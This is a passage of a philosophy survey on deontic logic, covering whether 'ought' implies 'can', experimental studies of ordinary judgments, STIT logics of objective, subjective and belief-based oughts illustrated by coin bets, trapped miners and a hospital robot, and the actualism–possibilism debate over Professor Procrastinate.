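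Another defence appeals to the use of "ought" to guide action. R. M. Hare's version, which *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (2024) discusses, is that the principle explains why people cannot rationally deliberate about doing the impossible. If "ought" is used to settle what to do, it can only apply to something the agent could do. This is a good argument about advice to an agent who is still deciding, but it does not obviously extend to someone else's later judgment about the agent. Impossibility also rules out rational deliberation only if the agent *believes* the act is impossible. Yara can sensibly deliberate about going to the post office if she does not know that it has closed.

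Peter Vranas offers a more systematic defence in *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (2007). He argues that an obligation corresponds to a reason for action, and that a reason for action corresponds to an action the agent could perform, which requires both ability and opportunity. A trained swimmer who is far from the water therefore has no obligation to rescue a drowning child. The step from reasons to possible actions is disputed. In its favour, it explains why nobody now has a reason to prevent the First World War, although preventing it would have been good. Critics can answer that a reason may exist even when it is impossible to act on. Bart Streumer has defended the principle along similar lines, but *Against Some Recent Arguments for ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’* (Henne, Semler and colleagues, 2019) contends that his arguments fail to support it.

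### Counterexamples and replies

The best-known counterexamples are about people who make themselves unable to do their duty. Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away, but doesn't feel like going and stays at home until 11:45, when it is too late to get there. If inability cancels duties, Adams has got rid of his duty to meet Brown by making it impossible to fulfil. In 1984 Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used cases like this to argue that "ought" does not entail "can".

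Defenders reply that the duty existed earlier. In Cohen's formulation of the principle, if an agent ought to do something at time t, the agent can do it at t. At 11:30 Adams could still reach Brown by noon, and he ought to have set off. By 11:45 he has already violated that duty, so the fact that it no longer holds does not excuse him. This fits with STIT, which evaluates duties at moments, as with the man who misses the plane to his aunt and then has a duty to call her instead.

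The reply works for Adams because he had made his promise before he stayed at home. It is harder to apply when the duty would only have arisen later. Suppose a lifeguard gets drunk before work, and a swimmer then gets into difficulties. While the lifeguard was sober, no swimmer needed rescuing. Staying fit for work is a reasonable duty, but the defender has to think of it and add it separately to find something the lifeguard did wrong.

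Sinnott-Armstrong proposes that "ought" suggests "can" in conversation but does not entail it. Telling people what they ought to do is usually pointless unless they can do it, so listeners assume that they can. A speaker can cancel this suggestion without contradiction: "You ought to be there at noon, but you've made sure that you can't." Entailments don't allow this, so "He is a bachelor, but he is married" is a contradiction.

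Peter Graham, in *'Ought' and Ability* (2011), argues instead from judgments about justified force. Suppose a surgeon is about to kill a healthy patient for organs that would save five others. A bystander may use force to stop the operation, apparently because the surgeon is doing wrong. The bystander may still use force if the surgeon is acting from an irresistible compulsion, so it seems that the surgeon is still doing wrong and ought to refrain, despite being unable to. But protecting the victim may be enough to justify the force. A bystander may also restrain a sleepwalker who is about to push somebody down the stairs, and few people would say that the sleepwalker is violating a duty.

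E. J. Lemmon rejected even the weakest version, that what a person ought to do must be logically possible, because in a moral dilemma a person can have both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. In many dilemmas, the duties don't directly contradict each other. Yara can keep either of her two promises but not both, so her case counts against the ability version only if her separate duties combine into a single duty to keep both.

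### What do ordinary speakers think?

These arguments rely heavily on what sounds right to say about Adams or Yara, and since 2015 several groups have asked people outside philosophy about such cases. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) reports eight experiments with about 40 online participants in each condition. In one story, Walter promises to pick up Brown from the airport but has a serious car accident on the day. Participants chose one of four statements combining "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able". Of those who read about the accident, 80% chose "obligated, but not physically able".

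The results were similar when no promise was involved. In another story, a girl is drowning and the only person nearby, Michael, has had paralysed legs since birth. Of the participants, 95% said that he ought to save her but is not able to. The figure was also 95% in a version where no human could have swum fast enough. Of those asked about Walter's obligation, 85% called him obligated but unable, but 97% of a separate group asked about blame called him unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that ordinary morality rejects "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

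Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, suspected that the participants were only summarising the story, in which a promise is followed by an accident. They repeated the airport question with 123 people and three sets of answers. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated, but not able". When the answers read "obligated, *even if* not able" and "not obligated, *because* not able", only 5% chose the first and 88% chose the second. Reversing the clauses, to "not able, but obligated", produced an almost even split.

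They also asked 43 people the original question and followed up on their answers. Of the 31 who accepted that Walter was literally unable and chose "obligated, but not able", 23 said they did not mean he was still obligated after the accident. One explained that Walter was obligated "until he became physically unable to do so".

In four further studies, Kurthy and colleagues asked whether the person was *still* obligated under the circumstances, and told participants there was no correct answer. The table compares their results with Buckwalter and Turri's for the same situations.

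| Situation | Buckwalter and Turri: obligated but unable | Kurthy and colleagues: still obligated |
|---|---|---|
| promise to pick up a friend, then a car accident | 80% | 1 of 127 people |
| playground worker sees broken glass, then sudden paralysis | 88% ("duty"), 98% ("ought") | 14% |
| lifeguard, two swimmers too far apart to save both | 93% | 21% |
| passer-by sees a girl drowning, then sudden paralysis | 88% | 27% |

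The new wording supplied a reason for answering "not obligated", but this seems to have had little effect on how people answered. In the playground study, half the participants saw answers without "because" and "even if", and 84% of them chose "not obligated", compared with 88% of the others. Many who answered "still obligated" explained that the lifeguard should at least *try* to save both swimmers, or that Michael's paralysis was only fear and he should pull himself together. These explanations are consistent with the principle, because they are about something the person could do.

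Kurthy and colleagues' criticism is convincing for the stories in which somebody becomes unable to act. It explains less about the story in which Michael has been paralyzed all his life, because he could never have swum to the girl and so had no earlier duty for participants to report. They reran only the version with sudden paralysis. Nobody asked the 95% what they meant, and some may have meant only that the situation called for a rescue.

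None of these people had deliberately caused their own inability. Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, therefore compared the story of Adams with a version in which he leaves on time and his car breaks down. They asked whether participants agreed that, at 11:45, Adams still ought to meet Brown at noon. 68% disagreed when the car had broken down, but 60% agreed when he had stayed at home on purpose. Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the research, said in the Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant’s ‘ought implies can’ principle* (2016) that many people find this unfair, "but I think that's the way morality is".

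Cohen reports that when Michael Hannon repeated the question about the deliberate case, 70% agreed that Adams still ought to meet Brown. Hannon then asked what they meant, and 58% of those who had agreed chose the statement that Adams ought to *have* met Brown and should have left earlier. That leaves at most 29% of all participants who clearly thought that he had a duty to do what was now impossible. But the follow-up question was not neutral, because participants had to choose between the two statements even if they believed both that Adams still had the duty and that he should have left earlier.

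In a second experiment, with 195 participants and only the breakdown story, Chituc and colleagues found that ratings of "ought" correlated with ratings of blame but not with ratings of "can". Henne and colleagues treat this as evidence that blame, not ability, drives judgments about duty. Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed the third experiment, using only participants who agreed that the person could not keep the promise, and found that "ought" correlated with both "can" (r = 0.32) and blame (r = 0.40). Neither result is strong evidence, because once everyone in the analysis agrees that the person is unable, ratings of "can" differ only in how firmly participants agree, and the principle makes no prediction about that.

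The largest of these studies has a more basic problem. Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi, in *"Ought Implies Can," Framing Effects, and "Empirical Refutations"*, asked 1,070 people about a train passenger who stays seated when a person on crutches gets on. In the "unable" version, the passenger is asleep. Participants tended to agree that the sleeping passenger ought to give up the seat, and Kissinger-Knox and colleagues conclude that people assign duties to agents they think cannot fulfil them. But the median response to the statement that the sleeper *can* give up the seat was "somewhat agree". Each participant also rated only one of the two statements, so no participant said that the sleeper ought to give up the seat but cannot.

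They also found, more usefully, that people were readier to say that a sleeping passenger ought to stand up when the passenger was "you" than when it was "Alex". They argue that, since this change should not affect the duty, such judgments are too unreliable to refute the principle that "ought" implies "can", and that the evidence shows only that the principle is not intuitive.

### What can such judgments settle?

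The experiments bear most directly on the claim that "ought" implies "can" because of what the words mean. Henne and colleagues compare this claim with the claim that "bachelor" entails "male", which would be false if competent speakers regularly called Pat a bachelor while knowing that Pat was not male. Semler and Henne (2019), in *Recent experimental work on “ought” implies “can”*, review the evidence and think it counts against both an entailment and the view that "ought" presupposes "can". The deliberate version of Adams's story supports their conclusion to some extent, though less after Hannon's follow-up. When the inability is nobody's fault, the better-designed studies show that most people withdraw the duty. This result is equally compatible with an entailment and with Sinnott-Armstrong's view that "ought" suggests "can" in conversation, since most contexts would not cancel that suggestion.

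A survey cannot show whether Adams has the duty, because most people could be wrong about that. Nor can it refute a theorem about ⊙[i], because the operator's meaning is fixed by its definition. Henne and colleagues argue that philosophers who use a special "ought" must say so and explain why it is better than the ordinary one. A logician meets the first requirement by writing down the definition. Justifying the operator's use is harder, and depends on whether the purpose is to choose an action or to record who has failed in a duty.

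### An agent that disables itself

Suppose the storeroom door is now always open, and the hospital robot has to deliver a medicine at noon. It can do so only if it charges its battery at eleven. It does not charge, so at noon it cannot move.

If "ought" implies ability at the same moment, the robot has no duty at noon to deliver the medicine. It violated its duty at eleven, when it failed to charge and charging was the only way to make the delivery. A monitor that checks only the duties in force at noon would miss this, so it has to record violations when they occur. If the order for the medicine arrived at half past eleven, the robot had no such duty at eleven. It is then in the same position as the drunk lifeguard, and its designer needs to have given it a standing duty to stay charged. If the battery failed suddenly instead, the duty would also lapse at noon, but the robot would not have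 violated it earlier.

If "ought" implies only actual possibility, the duty that the medicine be delivered can remain after the robot becomes unable to deliver it, as long as a nurse still could. This keeps the unmet need on record and makes clear that someone else may step in. It does not help the robot decide what to do, because the robot can no longer ensure the delivery.

Someone who rejects the principle altogether can hold that the robot ought to deliver the medicine even if nobody can. Every option is then a violation, but an axiom of van Berkel's Logic of Action and Norms rules this out. A logic for this view would need contrary-to-duty obligations to specify the next best action, such as alerting the nurse. On Sinnott-Armstrong's view, "the robot ought to deliver the medicine at noon" may be true, but it would mislead a nurse who wasn't also told that the battery is flat.

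Under the "normatively able" principle, the robot also *ought to be able* to deliver the medicine at noon, so the flat battery is itself a failing. The model can express this only if it allows ideal worlds outside the present moment, because at noon the robot is unable to deliver in every world that can still come about. None of these principles excuses a robot that has a full battery but predictably won't go. Professor Procrastinate, a reviewer who could write a review but never will, is in the same situation.

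## What ought an agent to do when it does not know enough?

The dominance ought compares an agent's choices at the actual moment, whether or not the agent knows which moment that is. If the best action is to open a safe whose code is 37, the agent ought to enter 37 even if it does not know the code. Horty's *Epistemic Oughts in Stit Semantics* (2019) presents three puzzles which show that adding a knowledge operator to the logic does not correct such results.

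### Three bets on a hidden coin

In the puzzles as presented in Ramírez Abarca's thesis, *Logics of Responsibility*, Dolokhov lays a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and hides it from Nikolai. Nikolai can then bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. The puzzles differ only in their values.

| Puzzle | Right bet | Wrong bet | No bet | Result of the dominance ought | Plausible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
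| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Nikolai knows that he ought to bet | he has no duty to bet |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | he does not know of any duty not to bet | he ought not to bet |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | he knows that he ought to win | he has no duty to win, because he cannot knowingly do so |

"Agent i knows that φ", written Kᵢφ, is true at m/h if φ is true at every moment and history that i cannot tell apart from m/h. In puzzle 1, if the coin shows heads, betting on heads is worth 10, betting on tails 0 and not betting 5. The only optimal choice is to bet on heads, so Nikolai ought to bet. If the coin shows tails, the only optimal choice is to bet on tails, so he again ought to bet. Since "Nikolai ought to bet" is true at both of the moments he considers possible, he knows it. Yet if he bets, he may get 0, when he could have had 5 for certain by not betting.

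The problem arises because Dolokhov chooses before Nikolai, so the coin is not part of the background state against which the definition compares Nikolai's choices. If they had chosen at the same time, "heads" and "tails" would have been two background states, and dominance would have given the plausible verdict in all three puzzles. The proposed repairs treat an agent's ignorance much as Horty's original theory treats the simultaneous choices of other agents.

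### Action types

To compare bets across the two moments, a logic has to treat betting on heads as the same kind of action whether the coin shows heads or tails, but the choices in a STIT model have no labels to match them by. *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) therefore adds action types, which are repeatable kinds of action such as "bet on heads". Each choice at a moment is then an action token, one performance of a type.

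Horty's epistemic ought ranks types instead of tokens. For an agent i at moment m with finitely many choices:

- Type τ′ is at least as good as type τ if, at every moment that i cannot tell apart from m, each history on which i performs τ′ is worth at least as much as each history on which i performs τ.
- A type is optimal if no other type is strictly better.
- Agent i epistemically ought to see to it that φ if, at every moment that i cannot tell apart from m, φ holds on every history on which i performs an optimal type.

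In puzzle 1, betting on heads is worth 10 if the coin is heads and 0 if it is tails, betting on tails is worth the reverse, and not betting is worth 5 either way. None of these action types is better than another, so Nikolai has no duty to bet. In puzzle 2, not betting is worth 10 either way and is better than either bet, so he ought not to bet.

In puzzle 3, each bet is better than not betting, which is worth 0 whatever the coin shows. Nikolai therefore ought to bet, but he has no duty to win, because either bet may lose. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* lists not betting among the optimal actions, contrary to its own definition, but the thesis corrects this.

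Types have several drawbacks. In Horty's models, an agent's knowledge depends only on the moment, so Kᵢφ → □φ is valid and an agent can know only what is settled. Expressing that Nikolai knows he is betting on heads therefore requires a separate operator. The models also require the same types to be available at indistinguishable moments, a condition that Horty's language cannot express because it has no names for types. According to the thesis, whether the logic has a complete axiomatization is an open problem.

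Horty's ranking of types also no longer compares choices within each background state. It therefore fails to rank the robot's choice worth 6 or 2 above the one worth 5 or 1, even if the robot knows everything except what the nurse is about to do. Bringing background states back into the definition easily fixes this.

### Ranking what an agent can knowingly do

*Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018) solves the puzzles without labels. It defines an agent's ignorance over pairs of a moment and a history. Nikolai cannot tell betting on heads when the coin shows heads from betting on heads when the coin shows tails, but he can tell both from betting on tails. These distinctions are enough to group his choices into the three things he can knowingly do.

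Let L be a choice of agent i at moment m. The *epistemic cluster* of L at another moment m′ is the set of histories through m′ that i cannot tell apart from some history in L. For instance, the cluster of "bet on heads" at the moment where the coin shows tails contains the history on which Nikolai bets on heads and loses. The later versions of the logic, which restore background states, then define a subjective ought:

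- L′ is subjectively at least as good as L if, at every moment that i cannot tell apart from m and in every background state there, each history in the cluster of L′ is worth at least as much as each history in the cluster of L.
- A choice is subjectively optimal if no other choice is subjectively strictly better.
- With finitely many choices, i subjectively ought to see to it that φ, written ⊙ₛ[i]φ, if φ holds throughout all clusters of all subjectively optimal choices.

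Horty's original operator, ⊙[i]φ, remains in the language as the *objective* ought. Nikolai's knowledge in puzzle 1 then causes no problem, because he knows that some bet is best given the facts but has no subjective duty to bet. Neither ought implies the other. In puzzle 2 he subjectively ought not to bet, but if the coin shows heads he has no objective duty to refrain. In puzzle 3 he objectively ought to win but has no subjective duty to do so.

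Two principles hold for the subjective ought but not for the objective one:

- ⊙ₛ[i]φ → ◇Kᵢ[i]φ. If i subjectively ought to see to φ, i can knowingly see to φ. This is "ought implies can" with know-how included.
- ⊙ₛ[i]φ → Kᵢ□⊙ₛ[i]φ. An agent always knows what it subjectively ought to do.

These principles require the models to meet two conditions. Indistinguishable moments must offer the same options, which the language can express as ◇Kᵢφ → Kᵢ◇φ, and agents can know only what their own actions guarantee, Kᵢφ → [i]φ. The second condition is restrictive because it means that, as the robot sets off, it can know that the nurse is holding the door only if the nurse acted earlier.

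Even without types, the axiomatization is unfinished. Ramírez Abarca gives complete systems for the objective and the subjective ought separately. The combined system in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* is complete only for models that give each history two values, one for each ought. Whether a combined system can be complete for models with a single value per history remains open.

The two approaches differ less than the arguments for them suggest. The thesis shows how to turn any of Horty's models with finitely many choices into one without action types. If the subjective ranking ignores background states, the translation of each formula has the same truth value in the new model. *Doing without action types* had argued for the same conclusion about ability. A model without types must still specify which bets Nikolai cannot tell apart, which is the information the type labels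 carried. The labels are the more natural choice for a robot with a fixed list of commands, where they already exist, but the version without them is more convenient for proving theorems.

### Ten miners and two shafts

Puzzle 1 has the same structure as a well-known case that Cignarale takes from Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane (2010). Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody outside knows which. Floodwater is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, and blocking the wrong one kills them all. If they block neither, the water divides and kills only one.

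| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if the miners are in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Most people think the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. But it also sounds right that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, they ought to block B. Since the miners are in A or in B, it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. According to the thesis, the most popular response is to restrict reasoning by cases.

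Ramírez Abarca replies that the argument rests on a confusion between two oughts. The conditionals and the conclusion are true of the objective ought. The rescuers objectively ought to block the shaft the miners are in, but they have no subjective duty to block a shaft.

This blocks the unwanted conclusion but does not recover the original judgment that the rescuers ought to leave both shafts open. Blocking neither shaft saves 9 miners, while blocking A might save 10, so no option subjectively dominates another and the rescuers have no subjective duty to leave the shafts open. Changing the numbers would not help, because a choice that is subjectively at least as good as another is also at least as good at the actual moment. With finitely many choices, some choice is therefore optimal in both senses, so the two oughts can never require opposite things. They would have to in the miners' case,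 because the rescuers objectively ought to block a shaft and, on the common view, ought not to do so given what they know.

Cignarale's Deontic Action Model Logic uses expected value to reach the common verdict on the miners' case. It represents the case with six worlds, one for each combination of a shaft and a number saved (10, 9 or 0). Each action selects the worlds that could result from it, so blocking A selects "in A, 10 saved" and "in B, 0 saved". The formula Oᵢ(a | φ) is true if i can do a, φ holds afterwards, and no available action has a higher average value than a. Blocking either shaft has an average value of 5 and blocking neither has 9, so the rescuers ought to block neither. If they learn that the miners are in A, the values become 10 for blocking A, 0 for blocking B and 9 for blocking neither, so they ought to block A.

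The averages give every world the same weight, and Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities to future work. Probabilities can change what the rescuers ought to do. If the miners are in A with probability p, blocking A saves 10p miners on average, which is more than the nine saved by blocking neither shaft once p exceeds 0.9. Rescuers who are 95% sure the miners are in A ought to block it, although they would still be risking ten lives.

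The logic has some other oddities:

- Despite its reading as "under the condition φ", the second part of Oᵢ(a | φ) does not affect the averages. "The rescuers ought to block A, under the condition that the miners are in A" is false even when the miners are in A, because 5 is still less than 9.
- Tied actions all become obligatory. If blocking neither shaft saved five miners, the rescuers would have three duties and could fulfil only one. In such cases "may" would be a better reading than "ought".
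- The printed axiom for negation makes Oᵢ(a | ¬φ) equivalent to "i can do a, and Oᵢ(a | φ) is false". This fails for blocking A, which is not obligatory under any condition. Adding "a has the highest average" to the right-hand side repairs it.

### Acting on beliefs

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2021) extends the STIT approach by giving each agent a probability function. The expected utility of a choice is the average value of the histories in its clusters, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. Agent i *doxastically* ought to see to it that φ if φ holds throughout the clusters of every choice with the highest expected utility. If several choices tie for the highest, the agent therefore has only the duties common to all of them.

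One example comes from the 1982 film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetic is deadly if the patient has eaten within the past eight hours. The patient ate an hour before admission, but a mistake in the chart keeps the anaesthetist from finding out. She gives the drug and the patient dies.

| Choice | Empty stomach (probability 0.9) | Has eaten (probability 0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| give the anaesthetic | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
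| withhold it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three oughts differ in this case. Since the patient has eaten, the anaesthetist objectively ought to withhold the drug. Neither choice dominates given what she knows, so she has no subjective duty either way. Given what she believes, she has a doxastic duty to give it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen regard this as a good reason to excuse her.

The doctor's excuse depends heavily on the utility assigned to the patient's death. A utility of −1 makes the death only as bad as being ready for surgery is good. If its utility is v, giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 + 0.1v, which is negative when v is below −9. On any realistic scale, a doctor who thinks there is a 10% chance of killing the patient ought to withhold the drug. The story is persuasive because the doctor trusts the chart, so a model of her should use a much lower probability of a full stomach.

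The definition also allows the probability of a full stomach to depend on what the doctor does. Suppose the drug is worth 2 on an empty stomach and 0 on a full one, while withholding it is worth 1 on an empty stomach and 0 on a full one. Giving the drug dominates. But if she thinks the stomach is empty with probability 0.1 if she gives the drug and 0.9 if she withholds it, giving it has an expected utility of 0.2 and withholding it 0.9. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use such a variant to prove that a subjective duty need not be a doxastic one. The result is hard to accept as a claim about duty, because the patient has already eaten or not, and withholding the drug cannot change that. A designer can avoid it by requiring the probabilities of past events to be the same for every choice.

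### Learning, telling and finding out

Some duties begin only when an agent learns something. Eric Pacuit, Rohit Parikh and Eva Cogan studied these duties in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* (2006). In an example from Ramírez Abarca's thesis, doctors who know that a patient is bleeding ought to stop the bleeding. Ramírez Abarca distinguishes this knowledge from knowing how to stop it. Doctors who don't know how have an excuse for failing, even if they know that the patient needs help.

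Learning can also end a duty. In puzzle 2, Nikolai ought not to bet, but if he sees that the coin shows heads, betting on heads is just as good as not betting, so the duty disappears. A system that stores its conclusions about what it ought to do must therefore recompute them when it gets new information.

When one agent lacks information, another who has it can have a duty to share it. In Cignarale's example, Alice has to choose between two drugs for a patient who, unknown to her, is allergic to the first. The first drug almost always works, but never for patients with the allergy, while the second works in 40% of cases. Alice considers the allergy as likely as not, so she puts the drugs' chances of success at about 50% and 40%, and she ought to give the first, which will fail. Her colleague Bethany knows about the allergy. If Bethany tells her, the chances become 0% and 40%, and Alice ought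 to give the second drug.

It seems obvious that Bethany ought to tell Alice about the allergy, but the averages alone do not imply it. Bethany thinks Alice might choose either drug whether or not she is told, so speaking and staying silent both have an average of 20. Cignarale derives the duty by adding the condition that Alice comes to know of the allergy and ought to act on it. A more direct argument would use the prediction that Alice will do what she ought to do given her information, so that silence leads to 0 and speaking to 40.

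A duty to find out can follow in these logics if asking is one of the options, although none of them has a special operator for it. Suppose the anaesthetist can first ask the patient about food, with no drawback, and will act correctly on the answer. Asking is then worth 1 if the stomach is empty and 0 if it is not. This is at least as good as giving the drug (1 or −1) and as withholding it (0 or 0) in both cases, and better in one. She subjectively ought to ask, whatever the probabilities. When asking has a drawback, the choice depends on expected utility. Rescuers who could locate the miners would save ten instead of nine, but only eight if two drowned during the search.

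This also answers the worry that agents could escape their duties by staying ignorant. An anaesthetist who avoids asking violates a duty at that earlier moment, as Adams does by staying at home until he can no longer keep his promise. The answer fails for an agent who has no idea that there is anything to ask about, because asking is pointless in every situation it considers possible. A ward that must notice when a patient gets worse therefore needs a standing duty to check.

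### Guilty minds

Criminal law makes similar distinctions between kinds of guilty mind, or *mens rea*. It treats causing harm knowingly as worse than causing it recklessly, and a few offences, called strict liability offences, require no guilty mind at all. In 2011 Broersen proposed a STIT logic in which the modes of mens rea correspond to violations of different kinds of obligation.

The operators already introduced can illustrate the idea. Let φ be the harm:

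- A duty not to see to φ is violated when [i]φ is true, which is enough for strict liability.
- A duty not to *knowingly* see to φ is violated only when Kᵢ[i]φ is true.

In the model of *The Verdict*, the anaesthetist sees to the patient's death, because giving the drug to this patient guarantees it. She does not do so knowingly, because she cannot rule out that the patient's stomach is empty and the drug is safe. She has therefore violated the duty of strict liability but not the duty to avoid knowingly seeing to the patient's death.

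Recklessness is harder to define, because a usable definition has to include how likely the harm was and what the agent hoped to gain. It therefore needs the probabilities and values of the doxastic ought as well as an operator for knowledge. If an agent were reckless whenever it caused a harm that it could not rule out and that another choice would certainly have avoided, the anaesthetist would be reckless, and so would almost every doctor whose patient dies of a known side effect.

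### Is there only one real "ought"?

Some philosophers hold that what an agent ought to do depends only on the facts, and that ignorance merely excuses a failure to do it. The way people take advice seems to support this view. If somebody who can see into the mine tells the rescuers that they ought to block shaft A, they will take this as a correction of their plan to block neither shaft, not as a remark about some other kind of "ought". A defender of the subjective ought can reply that the advice changes what the rescuers know, so they were right to leave both shafts open before they heard it but would be wrong to do so afterwards.

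The miners' case is a serious problem for the objective view. The rescuers do not know what they objectively ought to do, but they know that it is not leaving both shafts open, and yet they should leave both open. Rescuers who cared only about meeting the objective standard would pick a shaft to block at random and accept an even chance of killing everyone. A defender can answer that the objective ought determines which act is right, while a separate theory determines which act is reasonable. But the rescuers would then base their decision on that theory, not on the objective ought.

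The claim that only a subjective ought can guide action is also too strong. In a logic whose agents know every logical consequence of what they know, agents always know their subjective duties. But real agents may be unable to work out which option has the highest expected value before the water rises. Their beliefs may also be unreasonable. If a rescuer is certain for no reason that the miners are in A, the rescuer doxastically ought to block A, so some philosophers add an ought based on what the evidence supports.

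The objective ranking of outcomes is still necessary for calculating the average, but it is the wrong standard for judging single decisions. A rescue robot graded by the objective ought alone would fail every time it saved nine miners, but would pass half the time if it guessed.

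## Should an agent's duty now allow for its own later failures?

Many duties take several steps, and an agent may predictably take the first but not the second. In 1986 Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person to review it, and the best thing he can do is accept and then write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the work off and the book would never be reviewed, which is the worst result. If he declines, someone else will review it, though less well. *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019) sets out two conflicting judgments about the case, that the professor ought to accept and write the review and that he ought not to accept.

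The case has two moments of choice. The values are only illustrative.

```
m1 --- accept ---> m2 --- write --------> p1: 10
 |                  |
 |                  +---- do not write -> p2: 0
 |
 +---- decline -------------------------> p3: 5
```

Everyone in the debate agrees that the professor *can* write the review and that, once he has accepted, he ought to write it, since 10 is more than 0. They disagree about what he ought to do at m1.

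### Accept or decline?

Possibilists hold that an agent ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts open to the agent over the rest of their life. On this view the professor ought to accept, because the best series is to accept and write. Actualists compare what *would* happen under each option. Accepting would lead to a result worth 0 and declining to one worth 5, so on their view he ought to decline.

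*Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, by Cohen and Timmerman, traces the dispute to deontic logic. In 1968 Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that utilitarianism contradicts the principle that "ought" distributes over "and", O(φ ∧ ψ) → (Oφ ∧ Oψ). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates the conflict with an example from Harold Zellner. The best thing Tom can do is drive to campus and teach, so he ought to do both, and by distribution he ought to drive to campus. But if he drove to campus he would skip his class, which is worse than lending his car to a couple for a date. A utilitarian who judges each act by its results must then say that he ought not to drive to campus.

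Jackson and Pargetter, though actualists, respond by rejecting distribution. They hold that a duty depends on which options one is comparing. Between accepting and declining, declining is better (5 against 0). Among the three complete courses of action, accepting and writing is best (10 against 5 and 0). The professor therefore ought to accept and write, and he ought not to accept. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes their reason for separating the evaluation of options from the selection of a set of options. They say the selection depends on the question one wants answered.

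The professor cannot fulfil both his duty to decline and his duty to accept and write, which seems to refute actualism. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes the actual. reply. If the professor did accept and write, it would be false that he would not write if he accepted, so he would never have had a duty to decline. He can therefore do everything he ought to do.

This answer shows that the professor is not trapped, but it doesn't help him decide whether to accept the invitation, because one of his duties requires him to accept and the other forbids it. The choice of options can also produce strange duties. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and would kill if they did not gamble. If the options are gambling and not gambling, they ought to gamble, even though they could go to work.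 Jackson and Pargetter can reply that going to work is the best of all three options, but they then need a reason to compare those three rather than the two.

Rejecting distribution has a further drawback, because it also requires rejecting the more general principle that an agent who ought to do something ought to do whatever that entails. This principle already led to the odd conclusion that an agent who ought to post a letter ought to "post or burn" it. Blumberg and Hawthorne argue in *Inheritance* that one observation about such cases casts doubt on the general principle while another strongly supports it, and that existing theories of "ought" cannot explain both.

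Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) and Jordan Howard Sobel had avoided the clash in 1976 by giving up the other duty. In Goldman's version, one first picks the immediately available act with the best consequences, and only then asks what the agent ought to do next. So the professor ought to decline, and has no duty at m1 to accept and write.

### What counts against each verdict

Possibilism can require an act that would lead to disaster. If a life depended on the review and the professor would certainly not write it, possibilism would still require him to accept. Possibilists reply that this duty is unconditional, and that he also has a conditional duty to decline given that he will not write it.

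A friend who knows the professor well should surely advise him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, agrees that the friend should give this advice but denies that it is true. He compares the case to that of a child who always does the opposite of what you say. If hundreds of lives depend on the child's turning right, you should tell it to turn left, though it ought to turn right. The comparison is convincing for the friend, who cannot make the professor write, but much less so when the professor asks himself what to do, because he cannot answer that question with advice he believes to be false.

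The main complaint against actualism is that it excuses people too easily. The professor escapes a duty to accept merely because he is disposed to neglect the task. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one person today, in which case he will kill nobody tomorrow. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today, even though he could refrain from killing on both days.

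Possibilism also sometimes excuses bad character. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe Apathetic Andy, who could either play video games or read Peter Singer tonight, and could give to charity tomorrow in either case. Playing and then giving is as good as reading and then giving, so possibilism permits the games. But Andy will give only if he reads Singer first, so actualism requires him to read and is the more demanding view in this case.

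### Horty's strategies

Horty's dominance ought ranks the choices at a single moment. In *Strategic Oughts* (2001), a chapter of *Agency and deontic logic*, he extends it to plans over several moments and applies it to this debate. Broersen, Herzig and Troquard, in *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency* (2006), restate the definitions on which the extension rests:

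- A *strategy* assigns to each moment in its domain one of the agent's choices at that moment.
- A strategy *admits* a history if the history passes through at least one moment in the domain and, at every such moment, lies in the choice that the strategy prescribes.
- A *field* is a set of moments starting from the present one, with no gaps: if it contains a later moment, it contains every moment in between.
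- Within a field, a strategy must be *complete*, prescribing a choice at every moment that the agent could reach by following it, and *irredundant*, prescribing nothing at moments that following it rules out.

A strategy guarantees φ if φ is true at the present moment on every history the strategy admits. An agent can strategically see to φ if at least one available strategy guarantees φ, much as in ATL. Broersen and colleagues prove that ATL can be translated into a version of the logic.

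If the field is {m1, m2}, the professor has three strategies. "Accept, then write" admits only p1, "accept, then do not write" admits only p2, and "decline" admits only p3. "Decline" prescribes nothing at m2, because he never reaches m2 if he declines.

The agent has a *strategic ought* to see to φ, relative to a field, if every optimal strategy in that field guarantees φ. With values of 10, 0 and 5, only "accept, then write" is optimal, so the professor ought to accept and write. Distribution holds, so he also ought to accept, which is the possibilist verdict.

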